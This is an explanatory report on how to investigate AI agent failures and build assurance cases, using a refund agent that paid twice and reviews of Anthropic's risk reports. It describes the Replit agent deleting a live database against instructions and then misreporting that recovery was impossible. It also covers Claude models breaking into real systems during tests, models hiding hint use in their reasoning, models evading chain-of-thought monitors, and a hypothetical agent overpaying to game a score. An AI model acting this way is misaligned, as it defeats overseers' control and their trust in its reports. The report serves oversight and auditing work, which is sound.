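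Before changing anything, the investigator should run the restored state unchanged and compare the result with what happened originally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history to report how closely the two matched. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case the investigator has to compare how often each outcome occurs over many reruns.

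Rerunning the whole case from the customer's first email is less useful. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that later steps may then diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

To rerun the agent, the shop needs more than an ordinary log contains. It has to keep the full text that the model read, since a hash can't be fed back into a model, along with the sampling settings and the exact reply from each tool. It also needs copies of the databases and approvals as they were before the fault, the state of any random number generator, and continued access to the same version of the model. If the supplier can identify the server session, the shop should record that too, because of the leftover calculations described earlier.

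### How well people and models find the fault in a trace

An organization that can't rerun its agent has to ask a person or a language model to read the trace and name the step at fault. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a test of this skill based on 184 failures by teams of agents. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

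The researchers had the model GPT-4o read each trace in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole trace at once found the responsible agent most often (53.5% of the time), and going step by step found the responsible step most often (14.2%). Random guesses would have found the step about 11.6% of the time. On the longest traces, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the responsible steps.

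*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model has to find and classify 841 errors in 148 traces. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly located and classified 18% of the errors in research tasks and 5% of those in programming tasks. The programming traces were too long for three of the models to process.

Those models are old, and newer methods do much better by tracing how information passes between steps. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. Another then misread the table and counted *Wonder Woman 1984*, the film just below, and a later step reported five shared films instead of six. The DeFA method links the three steps and correctly identifies the misreading as the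 cause of the error.

The table shows how often methods running on the same model, GLM-5.2, found the exact step. Who&When Pro is a newer set of failed runs, each with one planted error.

| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Best other specialised method | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

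Planted errors are probably easier to find, because simply reading the whole trace scores almost 70% on the test where DeFA scores 80.3%. On Who&When, DeFA is wrong nearly half the time. *FALAT* (2026), which also follows dependencies, found the faulty step in 46.0% of failures by automatically designed teams of agents, but in only 29.1% of failures by a more elaborate team designed by people.

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and the label may be wrong or arbitrary. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined customer-service agents, which mostly failed by giving up. By convention, the label for such a failure goes where the agent gave up, usually at the end. A rule that always chose the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these runs. The researchers also replayed 596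 failures and found that only 66 contained an action that had put the goal out of reach. Many failures also have several causes. *EDGE* (2026) models how errors make later errors more likely, instead of looking for a single cause.

Some methods ask a model to predict the result of a rerun. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model judge whether repairing a step would have prevented the failure, without carrying out the repair. This is a quick way to choose which reruns to try first, but the answer is still an opinion about the trace, and such opinions vary. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

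More detailed records can also make it easier to find the step at fault, at least for the kinds of fault they were designed to capture. Shah and Kathrotia found this with their records of information transfers.

A feature shared by most incidents may be just as common among all cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks in one collection had reached the agent through replies from online services. They also noticed that 84.6% of the tasks they had classified delivered the attack that way, so the first figure did not show that such replies were especially dangerous. Similarly, if 90% of the shop's double payments went to credit cards, the shop should check what share of all its refunds go to credit cards before blaming the card system.

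### The agent's own account

If the investigator asks the agent why it paid twice, the agent will probably give a fluent answer. The model writes that answer afterwards from the conversation, generally without a separate record of the calculations that produced the payment. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. If an engineer has since restored the missing payment record to the conversation, the model will be working from a different text from the one it had when it made the second payment.

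Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text is better evidence because it existed before the payment and was part of the input the model used to select its action. If it includes "no refund has gone out yet", the investigator has a specific possible cause to test. But the text may leave out something that influenced the action.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. If adding the hint changed a model's answer to the one hinted at, the hint had influenced the model, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following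 hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Using a simple hint takes little thought, so a model can do it without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggled much more to hide their aims when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning. An elaborate scheme to overpay an accomplice would therefore be more likely to show up in the refund agent's reasoning than a simple tendency to pay again after an error. All these models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

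Models are also poor at checking their own reasoning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment in which models saw the same false claim either as their own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. An investigator who wants a model to review the refund agent's reasoning should therefore present it as someone else's work.

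### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a model as it works, and can sometimes directly test an explanation of what the model did. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrongly said that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

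Naagarajan and Streif used internal activity to detect failed runs. They recorded the numbers inside a model just before each action and measured how far they were from the average in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, this measure ranked the failed run as more unusual about 79% of the time, compared with 64% for transcript length. But if 1% of runs fail and 10% of good runs trigger false alarms, only 6% of the alarms will be real. An investigator also can't use the measure to find out why a run was unusual. The researchers looked for individual internal features that would indicate failure and found almost none.

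For the double payment, the most useful internal evidence would come from testing whether the model's internal activity reflected the first payment when it generated the second request. Researchers with access to the model's internals could look for activity that represents "already paid" and check whether strengthening it stops the second request. A shop that rents its model usually can't do this, but changing the conversation is a simpler way to test the same explanation.

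### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin published screenshots of what the agent wrote afterwards, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised.

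| The agent's account | Other evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the database without permission. | The data was missing, and Masad confirmed the deletion. | True |
| Nobody could restore the data by rolling the database back. | Lemkin tried a rollback and recovered the data. | False |
| It had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. | No record can confirm panic. | Only partly testable |

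The confession was accurate about the deletion, which might easily have led an investigator to believe the rest. If Lemkin had trusted the agent about the rollback, he might have given up on data that he could recover.

Reruns could test part of the claim about panic. An investigator could restore the state before the deletion, replace the empty query results with normal ones, and rerun the agent. If the agent then stopped deleting the database, the empty results had contributed to the deletion. The word "panicked" adds nothing to that finding, because a model trained on human writing could produce the word whether or not anything like panic occurred inside it.

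The explanation also drew attention away from a simpler cause. The agent could change the live database during a freeze because only an instruction prohibited it. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, a fix that works regardless of the agent's reasons.

### When an agent intended the result

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a way to test intention from behaviour. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about a result if it would have had no reason to act that way had the result been guaranteed anyway. Investigators can check this by rerunning the agent, without settling whether it has experiences.

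In the crash example, the model stopped requesting payment once its input showed that the customer had already received $450. This supports the finding that the agent intended to pay the refund the shop owed, not to pay twice, even though it requested both payments.

Suppose instead that the model's input contained the first payment and the rule, and the agent still paid again in 40 of 100 reruns, but stopped doing so when the investigator told it that the customer had already given the top satisfaction score. It would then make sense to conclude that the agent overpaid to get a better score, and the shop would know that correcting the restart wouldn't be enough. A finding like this depends on the agent's choices changing in a consistent way with what they would achieve. If the second payment appeared in one rerun out of 500 and no change to the input made it more or less common, calling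 it intended wouldn't help explain it.

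## Building the argument and having it independently checked

Once the shop knows why the agent paid twice, it repairs the restart procedure and puts the payment gate between the agent and the payment service. Before switching the agent back on, the shop must convince its auditor that these changes are enough. It has a proof about the gate, a test report, a protected log and a daily comparison with the bank's ledger, but each supports only part of that conclusion.

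An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, with its assumptions stated. The best-known kind is the safety case, which operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs have written for decades.

### An assurance case for the refund agent

The top claim has to be specific enough that evidence could prove it false. "The refund agent is safe" is too vague. The shop could make three claims about the next 90 days: the agent will never pay twice on one approval; it will split a large refund into small ones, which need no approval, in fewer than 1.5% of large-refund cases; and the shop will find any improper payment by the end of the next day. These claims apply only to the listed versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness, and only if the agent handles no more than 10,000 cases a month.

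| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The gate never pays twice on one approval. | A machine-checked proof | Used approvals stay marked as used. | An engineer restores an old backup. |
| 2. The agent can move money only through the gate. | The payment service's list of working passwords, which has one entry | The list covers every account the shop pays from. | Another tool has its own way to pay. |
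| 3. The agent splits fewer than 1.5% of large refunds. | No splits in 3,000 test runs, which count as 194 because they repeat 100 scenarios | Test cases resemble real ones, and the grader recognises a split. | Real customers ask for refunds in instalments, and no test customer does. |
| 4. The shop finds any improper payment by the end of the next day. | A daily program that compares the protected log with the bank's ledger and adds up the refunds on each case. It found 20 of 20 staged errors. | The bank's file includes every payment. | Money leaves from an account missing from the file. |

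The shop also has to explain why the four sub-claims together establish the top claim. If all the money goes through the gate, and the gate refuses used approvals, the agent can't pay twice on one approval. But the gate would allow a $450 refund split into three of $150, so the shop relies on tests to show that such splitting is rare. If 1,000 of the month's cases are large refunds and the agent splits 1.5% of them, there would be 15 split refunds that month, which the daily check should find.

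Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would make a step in the argument fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as a bank statement showing two payments would. Others only remove the reason for believing it. If the grader can't recognise a split refund, the agent may still be behaving well, but the clean test runs are no longer evidence that it is. The shop should answer each defeater with evidence or list it as unresolved.

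The test doesn't support the word "any" in the fourth sub-claim, because the daily check, like a grader that catches 20 of 20 planted violations, may still miss up to 14% of errors. The shop could weaken the claim or have someone inspect the program, which is short because it only matches payments and adds up amounts.

### A payment route outside the log

Suppose the goodwill-credit tool from the earlier example pays from the marketing department's bank account, with its own password, and writes nothing to the log. The agent uses the tool to send a customer a second $450.

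The second sub-claim is now false, so the proof about the gate no longer shows that the money is protected. The testers never gave the agent this tool, so their results don't cover it, and the daily check misses the credit because the bank's file leaves out the marketing account. All four sub-claims relied on the shop having listed every way to pay, so they were not separate layers of protection. An auditor should first look for shared assumptions like this one, and should ask the banks and payment firms for a list of the shop's accounts instead of relying on the shop's own list.

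A similar gap left one of Anthropic's findings incomplete. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the set only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

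Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the search, because by the calculation used for the staged errors, it could still miss about half of such incidents. The search's breadth is better evidence, because a broader search depends less on anyone's belief about which tests had internet access.

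### Changes that make the case expire

The shop's evidence describes particular software at a particular time, so each change can undermine a different part of the argument.

| Change | What the shop can no longer rely on | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model. | The test limit on split refunds | The proof and the daily check |
| Someone gives the agent a new tool that can move money. | The claim that the gate is the only route | The proof, though it may no longer protect the money |
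| An engineer edits the gate's code. | The proof, until the checker runs again | The daily check |
| The shop opens another bank account. | The single-route claim and the daily check | The proof |
| The holidays bring many returns without receipts. | The test limit, because the cases have changed | The proof and the daily check |
| The 90 days end. | The top claim, until someone reviews it | The records of what happened |

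Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. They would check the things that change faster more often: a review of management once or twice a year, a further review after each release or serious incident, and continuous automatic monitoring of settings. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. The shop can afford a strict rule of repeating its 3,000 tests after every change of model or prompt, which would cost $600 each time at 20 cents a run.

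An assumption can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its misuse filters had a gap for eleven months, and it changed an earlier risk rating to a worse one. The shop should therefore test its assumptions on a schedule, for example by staging an error every week to check that the daily program still works.

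Some companies try to avoid rewriting the case for every version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a report that covers two Claude models and that Anthropic also meant to apply to future models within a stated scope. But someone still has to show that each new model falls within that scope, which may take many of the same tests.

### Confirming evidence and how to counter it

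The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they gather evidence that it is and explain away the rest. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long made this argument, and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 illustrates it. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but it caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

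Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have been the best chance of preventing the accident. He suggested calling safety cases "risk cases" to change what their authors look for.

One remedy is to write down the counter-arguments. For the refund agent, the shop could pay someone outside the project to argue that each sub-claim is false, and include those arguments in the case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does some of this. It lists four ways its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) could be wrong, including that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may catch mistakes, but it can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Anthropic also chose which doubts to list.

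The shop can also fix its criteria in advance, as for the staged release, so that nobody can later explain away a bad result. But criteria can be vague, and they can change. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between its two 2026 reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, but readers then need to see both versions and the result under each.

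*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different objection, that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, would have outsiders spend less effort checking structured safety cases and more on investigating the open questions and publishing what they find. The objection is weak against the refund agent's case, because a bank statement can contradict its top claim. It applies much more to a supplier's assurance that the underlying model has no hidden aims, because the shop can't check that.

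The last remedy is independent review, but how much it adds depends on what the reviewer is able to see.

### Four levels of outside checking

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

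| Level | Access and duration | What it can detect | What it can't detect | Readiness in January 2026, and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. The auditor can use several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and read some internal documents. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment | Possible already. $300,000 to $600,000 |
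| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. The auditor gets partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of training logs, safety cases and interviews with staff. | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026. About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. The auditor has full access to all models, monitors them continuously and may examine anything. | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, and tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027. Several million dollars a year |
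| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams make surprise inspections and use checks built into the hardware. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027. Several million dollars a year |

The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments being made soon, and Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. The largest step is from the second level to the third. At the lower levels, the auditor looks mainly for mistakes and carelessness and assumes that the company isn't actively lying.

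An audit can also be accurate about the system it examined but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing the best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. For example, the shop might show its auditor the refund agent without mentioning a trial copy that also has a working password for the payment service.

No shop would buy even the cheapest of these audits, at $300,000, for a refund agent. If the agent duplicates one $450 refund a month, the shop loses $5,400 a year, so the audit costs more than 55 years of duplicate refunds. The shop can rely on audits of the model company for claims about the model, and have its ordinary auditor check the gate, passwords and bank accounts.

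Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. In February and March 2026, METR piloted an assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, so the assessment covered more than released products.

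Outside assessors have since gained much deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and office space, according to the journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. In November, OpenAI named four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to carry out assessments from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

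These arrangements give access similar to AAL-2's, and in some respects go beyond it. But AAL-2 also requires auditors to reproduce some of the company's own evaluations and to confirm that the models they examined are the ones in use, so access alone doesn't show that an assessment has reached that level.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outside checking can add. In the misalignment section of the August report, the third of eight main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's conduct everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four sub-claims, each of which rates the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The sub-claims concern earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment.

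Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of four pieces of evidence reduces the odds by a factor of four. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. If all four would look the same for a model that was hiding its aims during tests, together they may count for little more than one, which would leave the probability near 20%. A reviewer of any assurance case therefore has to ask how far its pieces of evidence rely on the same assumptions.

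In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

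METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it checked the argument and not the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

In all four of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised part of the case:

| What METR reviewed | View of the conclusion | View of the case |
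|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several sub-claims were weak, and the model may have recognised alignment tests. |
| Automated research, February | Agreed that the risk was very low | The evidence was inadequate to establish it. |
| Misalignment, August | Best guess was that the risk was low | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
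| Automated research, August | Agreed that the risk was low | Models may have crossed the early-warning threshold. |

The February review of automated research is the clearest example. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Since the model's release, however, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

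METR was more confident in its review of the sabotage report partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but it didn't exist yet when Anthropic was deciding on the release.

A reviewer's reasons for agreeing also determine when the agreement expires. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the models' limited abilities, so their agreement weakens as models improve, even if Anthropic's tests keep giving the same results. For the refund agent, the auditor might believe double payments are unlikely because the gate blocks them, but think the test of split refunds is worthless. The auditor should therefore give separate opinions on whether the top claim is probably true and whether the shop's case establishes it. If the auditor signs only the first, the shop might remove the gate and keep citing the opinion.

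In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its initial guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation.

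By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Separate reviews make sense because each move changes the conditions. For example, evidence that a model can't escape a closed research environment does not show what it would do with access to an employee's email and files.

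### Whether the reviewer is independent

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that their pay not depend on the result. They acknowledge that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh. In other professions, it is a concern when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Auditors would struggle to stay under that limit in a field with so few leading companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

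*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. The October arrangement addresses part of this criticism by removing the veto, but voluntary access is still easier to withdraw than a legal right of inspection.

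METR repeatedly agreed that risks were low. A good reviewer would have agreed if the risks really were low, but an overly friendly one would have agreed too, so the agreement doesn't show which kind METR was. Its published criticisms are better evidence that it was a good reviewer, since a friendly reviewer would have had reason to leave them out. Cotra proposes publishing enough of the evidence for outside scientists to judge both the company and its reviewer.

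The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it pays its auditor. It can agree on a fixed fee beforehand, have the auditor report to the owners rather than the refunds manager, and let the auditor choose which cases to examine.

### What to give each reader

Most readers don't need the whole assurance case, and some of it would expose customers or help fraudsters.

| Reader | What to provide | What the shop or supplier may withhold |
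|---|---|---|
| The customer who was paid twice | Records of their own case, a plain account of the error, and proof that the records match the protected log | Other customers' data, passwords and fraud checks |
| A business that wants to buy the agent | The top claim and its conditions, the test report, the statement of each theorem, unresolved doubts, and the changes that end the case | Source code, the test cases held back for future use, and personal data |
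| The auditor | The full case, failed tests and earlier versions, access to the software and logs, and records direct from the bank and payment firm | Very little. The auditor can inspect the most sensitive material on site without taking copies. |
| A regulator | The declared purpose, technical documents, incidents, relevant logs and the auditor's full report | Material outside the regulator's legal powers, and confidential legal advice |

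If the agent also rated customers' creditworthiness, the EU AI Act would let national authorities demand the provider's documentation and logs once its duties for high-risk systems apply. The Act also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, so secrecy would be a poor reason for the provider to refuse.

The supplier has a good reason to keep the held-back test cases from a buyer, but no good reason to hide that two earlier versions of the agent failed. It should describe in general terms anything it removes, explain why it removed it, and state whether the conclusion depends on it.

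METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) follows this practice. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust, though they can't check the redacted evidence themselves. METR notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

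Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference from an unexplained refusal, as financial auditors may do and as EU courts can when a defendant withholds evidence. If the shop won't let its auditor see the marketing account, the auditor should assume that refunds may have left through it.
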